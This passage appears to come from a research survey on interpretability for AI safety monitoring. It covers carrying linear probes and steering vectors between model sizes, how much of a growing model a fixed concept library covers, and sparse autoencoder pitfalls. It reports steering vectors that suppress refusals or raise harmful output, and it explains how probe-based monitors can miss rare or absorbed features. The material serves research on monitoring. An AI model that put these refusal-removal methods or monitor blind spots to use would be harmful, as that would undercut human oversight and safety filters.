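A larger model with new concepts breaks the assumption of equal concept families, because some of its probes give scores that no probe on the small model can reproduce. We can restore equality by allowing only probes for the old concepts on the large model. The old probes then transfer exactly, but the score of any new concept depends at least partly on directions that the shared space leaves out. The theorem also cannot show that a larger model keeps the small model's concepts, because it assumes this.

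Lee and Kondor motivate the affine map with a result about two models of equal width with linear output layers. If the models always produce the same output scores, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map. But companies build larger models to get different and better outputs, and probes often read middle layers, which the result does not cover. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree, and acknowledge that the relation between middle layers need not be affine.

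They also bound the error of a transfer between models whose concept families differ slightly. The bound is the size of that difference divided by the smallest singular value, above a cut-off, of the matrix of probe weights. This value shrinks when probes in the library are near-duplicates. For example, probes for toxicity and for insults may have almost the same weights, so the map has to use a very small difference to recover what distinguishes them. A library of similar probes is therefore harder to transfer accurately than a varied one of the same size.

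### Transported probes in practice

Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and carried them to other models without labels from those models. They aligned each new model only with the directions the 11 probes use. The table gives AUROC for the five main concepts, with a network with random weights as a control.

| Concept | Original probe on 7B | Carried to Qwen2.5-14B | Carried to Mistral-7B | Carried to random network |
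|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

On the 14B model, no carried probe's score fell by more than 0.05, but the jailbreaking probe's error nearly tripled, from 0.026 to 0.074. None of the five carried probes did better on the larger model, whereas Wu and Wei's refitted probes generally improved when the model doubled in size. Carried probes are still useful when labels are scarce, since those for toxicity and sentiment matched or beat new probes that Lee and Kondor trained on 500 labels from the target model.

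The results for Mistral-7B, a model of similar size from another company, varied much more between concepts. The sentiment probe transferred almost perfectly but the jailbreaking probe transferred poorly, so the success of one probe in a library is weak evidence about the others.

Lee and Kondor also compared their restricted map with a map fitted to the whole activation. They used a library of eight probes and carried a privacy-violation probe that was not in it. Only 1.4% of this probe's direction lay within the directions the library covers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 when carried by the full map and 0.681 when carried by the restricted map. The restricted map thus provides a warning that a concept lies outside the library, but it loses a probe that would have worked with the full map.

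In a larger test with 21 concepts, about a quarter had less than 5% of their direction within the library's span, yet transferred through the full map to all three target models with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Lee and Kondor call these cases silent failures because nothing in the library indicates in advance that the probe will work, but the name is misleading, since the probes did work.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched pairs of language models of different sizes from the same family. Model stitching runs text through the early layers of one model, converts the activations with an affine map, and finishes the computation in the later layers of another model. If the second model still predicts text well, the map has preserved the information that model needs. Chen and colleagues jointly trained one map from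 the smaller model to the larger and another from the larger to the smaller, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other.

Mapping down did less damage than mapping up in all three model pairs tested. Mapping from Gemma 2 9B to 2B gave a next-token loss 8% higher than the 2B model's own. Mapping from 2B to 9B gave a loss 39% higher than the 9B model's own, which was also higher than the 2B model's. This is encouraging because carrying a probe from a small model to a large one requires only the downward map.

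The probing tests used Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters and eight yes-or-no classification datasets. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the 70M model's activations, then mapped the 160M model's activations into the smaller model's activation space and applied the probe unchanged. It was about as accurate as a probe trained on the 160M model itself.

Chen and colleagues also tested probes that read between 1 and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. On most datasets, the unchanged probes did significantly better than probes on random features. Probes retrained on the carried features, using labelled examples from the 160M model, came close to probes built on that model's own dictionary. This shows that the features survive the map, but it is little evidence that the old probe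 does, because retraining gives the probe new weights. A team without labels for the large model could use only the unchanged probes.

### Steering vectors from small models

Most other work on transfer moves steering vectors. Transferring a steering vector uses a map from the small model to the large one, whereas transferring a probe uses a map from the large model to the small one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that transferred probes usually kept more of their performance than transferred steering vectors. Successful transfer of a steering vector still supports the idea behind probe transfer, because it shows that a direction from the small model affects the large model's behaviour in the expected way.

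Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map exists between models that share training data and a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). They start from a universal set of features. A text activates a few of these, whose weighted sum is a vector f, and each model stores a compressed copy of f:

h_small = P_small·f + b_small

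h_large = P_large·f + b_large

If both models activate the same features with the same strengths, a map from the small model to the large one can undo the small model's compression and then apply the large model's. The map's matrix is P_large·P_small⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix loses information.

But nothing can restore what the small model's compression has lost. A map from 2,304 numbers can reach only a 2,304-dimensional part of a 3,584-dimensional space, so the upward map cannot be exact if the large model uses its whole space. The hypothesis therefore claims only an approximate match. The downward map doesn't have this problem if the large model keeps everything the small one represents. New features in the large model would break the condition that both models activate the same features, much as new concepts break Lee and Kondor's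 assumption of equal concept families.

Bello and colleagues tested the hypothesis mainly on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts to compute a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The 2B model's vector, once mapped to the 9B model, reduced refusals about as much as the 9B model's own vector did, though each average came from only 15 responses. They also used multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as seeking power. On most of these tasks, the mapped vectors' effects on the 9B model's answers correlated closely with those of its own vectors.

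Chen and colleagues found less consistent results on the same pair of models. They computed vectors that make a model answer in a given language, carried them from the 2B model to the 9B model, and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The carried vectors worked on average, but results for individual languages fell mostly into two groups. Some vectors did about as well as the 9B model's own, while others had almost no effect. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages.

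Dictionary features carried between two sizes of GPT-2 showed a similar split. Features that respond to structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred fairly well, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. Most concepts in a safety library concern meaning, so an average score for the whole library could hide probes that fail completely.

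How well a map works also depends on the text used to fit it. Huang and colleagues first fitted each map on examples of the concept they wanted to carry. Harmfulness vectors carried by these maps between three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters raised the share of harmful outputs from at most 4% to between 88% and 98%. When they fitted the maps on examples of a different concept, the share ranged from 32% to 94% and was below half for four of the six pairs of models. This is a large drop, although Huang and colleagues describe the result as strong generalisation. The results with a different concept are more relevant to a library of probes, which needs one map that works for every probe, including any that researchers add later.

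### Gaps of more than tenfold

Most of these transfers cover a small change in size. The larger model is twice the size of the smaller one for Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), 2.3 times for Pythia (70M and 160M), and 4.5 times for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B). *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) includes an eightfold gap, from a 1B to an 8B Llama model, but it maps the small model's activations into the large model's activation space and applies the large model's probe to them. Several of the methods it compares gave AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.72.

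Some proposals depend on transfer across much larger gaps in model size. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want laws that require AI companies to release small "analog" versions of their frontier models, with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters, so that outside researchers can develop safety methods on them. Results would then have to carry over to models 20 to 200 times larger. The two steering studies they cite as their main evidence cover much smaller gaps, from 0.5B to 3B parameters in one and from 1B to 8B in the other. The first, by Oozeer and colleagues, used a non-linear map, and Bello and colleagues note that it reported mixed or negative results for affine maps.

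In at least two steering experiments, the large model was more than ten times the size of the small one. Huang and colleagues carried a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B to the 7B model, which is 14 times as large. The vector produced harmful output in at most 54% of cases on the small model and in more than 85% on the large one. The small model had apparently learned the concept better than it could act on it. However, they built the map between the two models from examples of the same concept, which makes the transfer easier.

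Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, covers the widest gap in model size. He used one piece of reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B to build a direction that makes the model less likely to stop and doubt its work. He then mapped the direction into larger Qwen3 models and added it at paragraph breaks while they solved maths problems. On the 1.7B model, the direction reduced token use by 30.2% on 400 test problems. The table shows its effect after mapping, next to that of random directions sent through the same maps.

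| Target model | Size relative to 1.7B | Steering strength | Tokens saved | Tokens saved by random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.7 times | 0.75 | 31.9% | −6.6% |
| 30B | 18 times | 0.75 | 30.2% | −7.2% |
| 235B | 138 times | 1.5 | 35.1% | −3.5% |

The savings barely depend on model size, and the random directions made the output longer, so the maps alone don't explain the effect. But the two largest models are mixtures of experts that use only 3 and 22 billion parameters per token, and by that count the size gaps shrink to 1.8 and 13 times. Vitenko also had to tune the strength separately for each model. A transported probe may likewise need a new threshold, which requires some labelled examples from the large model.

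Vitenko tested whether a small model's probe could read a larger model's activations, but only for the 8B and 30B models. Steering the 235B model does not show that the probe could read it. The probe was a network trained to describe the 1.7B model's activations in words. To check the maps between models, he sent the large models' activations into the small model's space and back. This preserved 58% of their variance for the 8B model and 69% for the 30B model. When the activations also passed through a description in words, the figures fell to 33% and 39%, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model's own activations.

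He also tested whether the descriptions captured anything specific to the large model. This matters because many concepts in transfer studies, such as toxicity and sentiment, are properties of the text, so a monitor could detect them by running the small model on the same text and using the original probe. A transported probe improves on this only where the two models differ.

Vitenko took about 964 paragraph breaks per model where the small and large models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. He checked whether the descriptions of their activations differed in the same direction. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was between 0.09 and 0.19 for the 8B model and between 0.07 and 0.12 for the 30B model. The descriptions mostly reflected the text both models had read, and very little of what was specific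 to the larger one.

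## How much of a growing model a fixed list of concepts covers

Refitting a probe and carrying it to a new model both start with a concept that researchers have already named, so neither method can reveal a concept that the larger model represents but the list omits. If larger models represent more concepts, a fixed list covers a smaller share of them. How much smaller depends on whether every concept counts equally.

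### Counting features and weighing them

A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Coverage by count is the fraction of the model's features that the library describes. Coverage by importance weights each feature by how much it lowers the model's loss. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and their loss is the average of −log(the probability they gave to the token that came next).

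In the earlier example of the French sentence, coverage by count fell from 30% to 7.5% when the network grew from ten features to forty. If the three features with probes account for 60% of the small network's reduction in loss, and the thirty new features increase the total reduction by a tenth, coverage by importance falls only from 60% to 55%.

Without a full list of a real model's features, researchers can't calculate either figure. Dictionaries learned from the activations don't establish the number of features, since researchers choose how large to make them. Researchers can more easily measure the importance of one part of a network, by removing it. Gurnee and colleagues did this with neurons, which are the numbers that a transformer computes inside the layers that process each token separately. They found neurons in the Pythia models that respond to French, fixed one of them at zero,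 and measured the loss on French text. The loss rose by 8% in the 70M model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model, which has about 524,000.

The concept "French" is on the list for both models, but the neuron that matches it is much less important in the larger one. The larger model may have other neurons that do a similar job. A probe that reads a whole layer could pick up their contribution too, so importance probably drops less for a probe than for a single neuron.

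### Why larger models probably represent more features

An activation of 3,584 numbers has room for only 3,584 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more features than that has to use superposition. For example, three features can share an activation of two numbers if their directions are 120° apart. If one feature is present with a strength of 1, its probe reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, so a threshold of 0.25 identifies it. If two features are present, their readings drop to 0.5. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every probe reads 0. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together.

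Two-word phrases are well suited to superposition, because only one of them can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 such phrases, including "social security". The neurons they found also responded to many unrelated phrases, but adding the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

A larger network has more dimensions, so it can represent more features with less overlap. Training favors using the extra room because each additional feature lowers the loss a little. The evidence that larger models do represent more features is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to between 1 and 256 neurons and measured how performance changed with model size. Small models represented parts of speech and compound words in about as few neurons as large models did. Some other features, including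 many facts about people, had a neuron of their own only in the larger models. The smaller models may still have represented those features, spread over many neurons.

Larger models may also split a feature into several. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for it, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters could still detect all three but couldn't tell them apart. Anyone counting coverage would have to decide whether that probe covers three features, one or none.

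### Explanations for every neuron

One alternative to a fixed list is to write a new description for each neuron. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated this with GPT-4. The model read text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Each explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

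Bills and colleagues applied this technique to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement under the same title adds that the technique works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Even the good scores may be misleading, because *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that the most confident of these explanations had high error rates and little causal effect.

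Researchers have since improved the explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar method to features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, after training to explain its own features, explained them better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. How similar the explainer's activations are to those of the model it explains seems to matter more than the explainer's size.

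*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compares methods for labelling neurons in image models. Methods that take their labels from the fixed concept list behind *Network Dissection* did relatively poorly, probably because the list lacks concepts such as animal species, which neurons in later layers respond to. These studies compare methods and explainers but don't vary the size of the model being explained, so they don't show whether explanations still get worse as models grow.

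### Neurons that recur across models

The average score can fall while the number of neurons that people can understand grows. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind, based on counts of Rosetta neurons, which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models.

To compare two language models, the researchers ran about 10 million tokens of the same text through both. Different models split text into different tokens, so the researchers averaged each neuron's activations over the text between token boundaries that both models share. They then calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, and kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's most strongly correlated match.

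Each comparison used models of similar size, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. The language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For vision, Dravid and colleagues compared models that generate images with models that analyse them, up to 5 billion parameters. In both cases the number of Rosetta neurons, R, followed a power law in x, the average number of neurons in the paired models:

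R = c·x^a, with a between about 0.5 and 0.7

Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the number of Rosetta neurons by 1.4 to 1.6, but reduces their share of all neurons to 70–80% of its previous value. At these rates, a model with fifty times as many neurons would have 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share would fall to 14–31% of its original value.

Two controls suggest that the matching method doesn't produce this trend by itself. Untrained networks with random weights gave few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, so that the neurons no longer responded to the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

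The power laws fit closely, with R² around 0.99, but a close fit is less impressive for the several curves that have only three points. DINOv3, a family of image models, is an exception to the trend because its number of matches did not rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is an extra training constraint that keeps intermediate activations similar to those from earlier in training.

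Rosetta neurons also became more selective as language models grew. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, and checked whether a few tokens stood out. In larger models, a few tokens stood out more for Rosetta neurons, but hardly any did for other neurons at any size. For image models, GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 images that activated each neuron most and judged whether they shared one visual feature. The proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the rest. GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. In a separate test, it was 79% accurate at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

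This could help explain why neuron explanations got worse as models grew, since an average over all neurons increasingly reflects the unselective majority. But Dravid and colleagues did not test that, and they used different measures from Bills and colleagues.

The Rosetta neurons in larger models also responded more to specialised text. In the larger Pythia models, a larger share of their strongest activations came from code and mathematics, although every Pythia model trained on the same mixture of text. One neuron in the 6.9B model worked as a ready-made probe for JavaScript. When Dravid and colleagues used it to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, it achieved an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09.

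A list of concepts drawn from a small model's Rosetta neurons would probably omit many of these specialised ones. But the shrinking share of Rosetta neurons doesn't directly measure falling coverage, because models may share a feature that each of them spreads over many neurons, and the matching method would not detect it. Each comparison also used models of similar size, so the results don't establish whether a small model's Rosetta neurons have counterparts in a large one.

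### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features from most to least important and assume that importance w falls as a power of rank r:

w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β greater than 1

Each feature has an isolation score, s_r, which concerns the neuron most dedicated to it. The score is the variation in that neuron's activation due to the feature, divided by the variation due to everything else. With a score of 3, the feature contributes three times as much as everything else combined. Dravid and colleagues assume that a network with N neurons maximises

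Σ w_r·log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a blurred feature helps more than isolating an already clear one further. The limit on total isolation comes from the assumption that the total variation in the activations grows only in proportion to N.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. This requires w_r/(1 + s_r) to be equal for all of them, which gives

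s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 for all later ranks

Features ranked beyond the cut-off r₀ have no neuron to themselves and remain in superposition. The limit on total isolation fixes r₀, which grows roughly as N^(1/β). Dravid and colleagues assume that a feature produces a Rosetta neuron if its isolation reaches a threshold τ. The last feature to reach it has rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), so the number of Rosetta neurons also grows roughly as N^(1/β).

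Take β = 2 and τ = 3, and suppose the network grows until r₀ has doubled from 10 to 20. Treating rank as continuous, as Dravid and colleagues do, gives these values:

| | r₀ = 10 | r₀ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total isolation needed | 81 | 361 |
| Isolation of the most important feature | 99 | 399 |
| Isolation of the fifth feature | 3 | 15 |
| Features that reach the threshold | 5 | 10 |

Doubling the number of Rosetta neurons takes about 4.5 times as much isolation, and so a network with about 4.5 times as many neurons. This ratio approaches 4 in larger networks. Features that already had their own neuron also become much more isolated, which matches the rise in selectivity.

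The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between 1.4 and 2. Since Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately, the model's fit to the counts is weak evidence for it. The rise in selectivity is better evidence, because the model predicts it without further adjustment. In simulations, the matching method recovered the predicted counts from artificial activations constructed to have the predicted isolation scores. The simulations therefore test the matching method, not whether training divides capacity in this way.

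The model also assumes that the number of features grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons. If that is right, the share of features a fixed list covers must fall at least as fast as the network grows, but the Rosetta counts can't confirm it.

### Skills in order of frequency

An older theory makes a similar assumption about importance but leads to a lower exponent. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks learn more of them in the same order.

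Michaud and colleagues assume that the probability of needing the kth quantum for a prediction is proportional to k^(−β). If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount whenever a prediction needs it, the avoidable loss left after a model learns the first n quanta is proportional to the total frequency of the unlearned ones, which is roughly proportional to n^(−(β−1)). If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the avoidable loss falls as a power of model size with exponent β − 1. The overall loss falls smoothly because it averages over many sudden gains.

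If this is right, a larger model keeps all the quanta of a smaller one and adds rarer ones, which is about the best case for a fixed list. The concepts on the list stay valid and each contributes as much to prediction as before, so their share falls only because the added quanta increase the total.

Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to tell whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Larger networks solved more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on any one subtask dropped sharply at some network size, but the average loss fell smoothly.

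For real language models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of Pythia models fell as the models grew, with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a β of about 1.08. They also tried to estimate β more directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those with similar gradients. A gradient shows how each of the model's weights affects the loss on a prediction, so similar gradients suggest that the model used the same skill. One group, for example, consisted of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

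Two papers from 2026 still use the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* adapts it to explain why a more expressive type of network should improve faster with scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* uses it to argue that the number of quanta depends on the amount of distinct training text as well as on model size. A larger model trained on the same text may therefore add fewer features than expected from its size alone.

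There are good reasons to doubt that all learning comes in separate steps. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, not just one, and they acknowledge that larger models might learn entirely different things. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, and that the groups found from gradients often don't correspond to skills people can interpret. In support of separate steps, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average loss hides.

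Features can also improve gradually without new ones appearing. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a network has to estimate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. A linear probe read these probabilities from the final layer. Across 16 networks, the probe's error kept falling over 10 million training steps, roughly as a power law, and so did the networks' avoidable loss.

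The networks all had about 142,000 parameters, so scale here means training steps, not model size. In one network that Farrugia-Roberts trained for 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose again and then seemed to level off. He suggests that the network was settling on a representation slightly different from the ideal one, although his formula for this does not match the measured curve. A fixed list of concepts would have the same coverage by count throughout, even though the description became more accurate and then less accurate.

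### A library of 100 concepts

The two theories make it possible to estimate how much a fixed library might lose. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any real model. Suppose a library describes the 100 most important features perfectly, and the model grows from 10,000 features to 1,000,000. Coverage by count falls from 1% to 0.01%. If the importance of the feature with rank r is proportional to r^(−β), coverage by importance for a model with n features is

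(1 + 2^(−β) + … + 100^(−β)) / (1 + 2^(−β) + … + n^(−β))

With β = 1.1, close to the value that Michaud and colleagues inferred from the loss, the numerator is 4.28. The denominator is 6.60 for 10,000 features and 8.07 for 1,000,000, so coverage by importance falls only from 65% to 53%. The denominator never exceeds 10.58, however many features the model adds, so coverage never drops below 40%. The next table adds two higher values of β.

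| β | Coverage by importance, 10,000 features | Coverage by importance, 1,000,000 features | Limit for an endlessly growing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 65% | 53% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

With β = 2, the loss of coverage is negligible. If β were 1 or less, the denominator would grow without limit and coverage would approach zero.

Coverage therefore depends more on β than on the hundredfold growth in features. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of 1.24 from groups of tokens. If that estimate is uncertain by 0.2, β could be anywhere from 1.04 to 1.44, and coverage of the million-feature model anywhere from 43% to 90%. The results on Rosetta neurons imply a β of 1.4 to 2, but they reflect how valuable it is for a feature to be clearly readable in one neuron, which may differ from how often the feature is needed.

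Adding concepts to the library raises coverage, but high coverage requires far more of them. With β = 1.1, keeping coverage at 65% as the model grows would take about 515 concepts instead of 100, and reaching 90% would take about 62,000.

The example also assumes that researchers chose the 100 most important features, which maximizes the library's coverage. If they had chosen the features ranked 1,001 to 1,100, coverage with β = 1.1 would be 0.7% on the smaller model and 0.6% on the larger one. Real probes also make errors, although refitted probes tend to make fewer on larger models.

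### Rare features that matter

A feature's importance to the model's predictions may have little to do with its importance to the person using the library. Someone who runs a safety monitor may care most about a feature that the model almost never uses, such as one for a rare method of hiding malicious code. With β = 1.1, the feature ranked 50,000th accounts for less than a millionth of the total importance in the million-feature model, so leaving it out would make no visible difference to coverage by importance.

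In this example, the 10,000-feature model doesn't represent that feature at all, so researchers who built their library by studying the small model could not have found it.

One response is to weight features by how much they matter to the user. A monitor with six well-chosen safety probes could then have high coverage even if it describes almost none of the computation the model uses to make predictions. But users can't weight features they don't know exist, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that random samples of text will probably miss sufficiently rare ones. Their example is a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score much.

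Researchers could use the theory of quanta to prepare for some rare features. Michaud and colleagues propose forecasting the model size at which a skill will appear by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. A team could then add a probe before the model reaches that size, but only for a skill someone has already thought of.

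## Dictionaries and decoders learned from the model itself

A method that learns its directions from a model's activations might find features that nobody has thought of. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions. When researchers move to a larger model, they train a new dictionary, so neither the list of concepts nor any weights carry over. They can still keep the same dictionary size, limit on how many directions each activation may use, and amount of training.

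A learned dictionary improves on a human-written list only if it captures most of what the activations contain. Its features should also come from the model, so a second dictionary trained the same way should contain the same features.

### From activation to sparse code

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns an activation h into a code c, which has one number for each entry in the dictionary. A decoder then turns the code into an approximation of the activation, ĥ:

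c = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·c + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each row of W_enc, with its constant from b_enc, works like a linear probe whose negative scores count as 0. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its number in the code and adds the results. A row of W_enc and the matching column of W_dec together form a latent, which is a candidate feature.

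Training needs activations but no labels. It adjusts both parts to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(c)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The penalty S(c) measures how much of the code is in use, for example the sum of its numbers, and λ sets the penalty's weight. TopK versions instead keep the k largest numbers in each code and set the rest to 0.

In the earlier example of three features with directions 120° apart, suppose the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns both equal those directions, with no constants and with λ = 0.1. When one feature is present with a strength of 1, the rows give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the code is (1, 0, 0). The decoder reproduces the activation exactly, and the loss is 0.1. When two features are present at that strength, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features but halves their strengths. The decoder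 returns the activation at half its length, so the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35.

The ReLU removes some of the interference that superposition causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features stored in a single number. A decoder with a ReLU comes closer to recovering both features perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each.

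Researchers name each latent by reading the texts that activate it, or by having a language model do so. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, produced explanations for dictionaries of 32,768 latents. They scored each explanation by how well it separated 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that did not, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average was 0.72, and only a quarter of explanations scored above 0.8. A latent with a poor explanation still improves the reconstruction, so a dictionary reconstructs more of a model than it explains.

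### What a larger dictionary adds

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the approximation reproduces. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports it for four dictionary sizes on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token. Each dictionary was trained on 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. The last column gives the smallest tested number of distinct activations that came within 0.005 of the best result.

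| Latents | Explained variance | Distinct activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.653 | 20 million |
| 32K | 0.681 | 40 million |
| 64K | 0.703 | 80 million |
| 128K | 0.720 | 160 million |

Each doubling of the dictionary helps less than the one before. The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to these results levels off at 0.760, so even an infinitely large dictionary with unlimited data would leave about a quarter of the variation unexplained. This limit depends on the dictionary's design. A 32K dictionary of another design, which used about 100 latents per token, reached 0.763, but its descriptions are three times as long.

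To find out what the extra latents represent, Leask and colleagues added latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. If a latent reduced the reconstruction error, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and now counted it twice. The larger dictionary contained both kinds of latent at all four steps from 768 to 12,288 latents, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but some latents in each larger dictionary represented the same information in a different way.

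One such change is feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary with a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary for the same model had three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Latents can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it can describe the blue square with one. If S(c) counts active latents, the penalty falls from 2λ to λ, although the nine latents contain no new information. With ten colours and ten shapes, merging would increase the number of latents from 20 to 100.

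Leask and colleagues looked for combinations of this kind by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Counting latents is therefore a poor way to count features, because some latents are fragments of a feature and others combine several.

### When a general feature goes silent

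In absorption, a general latent stops responding to cases that have their own specific latent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), gives a clear example from an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often latents responded to inputs beginning with "a", grouped by their first two letters.

| Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
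|---|---|---|---|---|
| General "a" latent, dictionary of 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| General "a" latent, dictionary of 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| Specific latent, dictionary of 2,048 | – | 87% | 89% | 78% |

The decoder directions show the cause. In the dictionary of 2,048, the direction for "ab" is roughly 0.85 times a pure "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the general "a" direction. When the "ab" latent is active, it already supplies part of what the general latent would add. Leaving the general latent at 0 therefore reduces the number of active latents by one and only slightly increases reconstruction error.

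Absorption would be a serious problem for a monitor. A latent labelled "harmful request" could activate on most harmful requests but not on those about counterfeiting, because counterfeiting has its own latent. A monitor that relied on the general latent would miss those requests. Better reconstruction does not prevent this. When Koriagin and colleagues trained on more distinct activations, explained variance improved but absorption got worse in the 32K and 64K dictionaries.

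Peng and colleagues found that a latent matching the general "a" feature returned in still larger dictionaries. The dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when they allowed small dictionaries as many active latents as the largest one, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting. Across three hierarchies (letter prefixes, places and biological species), dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents had the best average match to both general and specific categories.

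### Whether the count of features settles

If a dictionary can always split features further, the count of features may never settle. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. To test whether the count settles, they used 64-neuron networks that had learned three parity tasks, each on four bits. These tasks are simple enough to limit the number of meaningful features.

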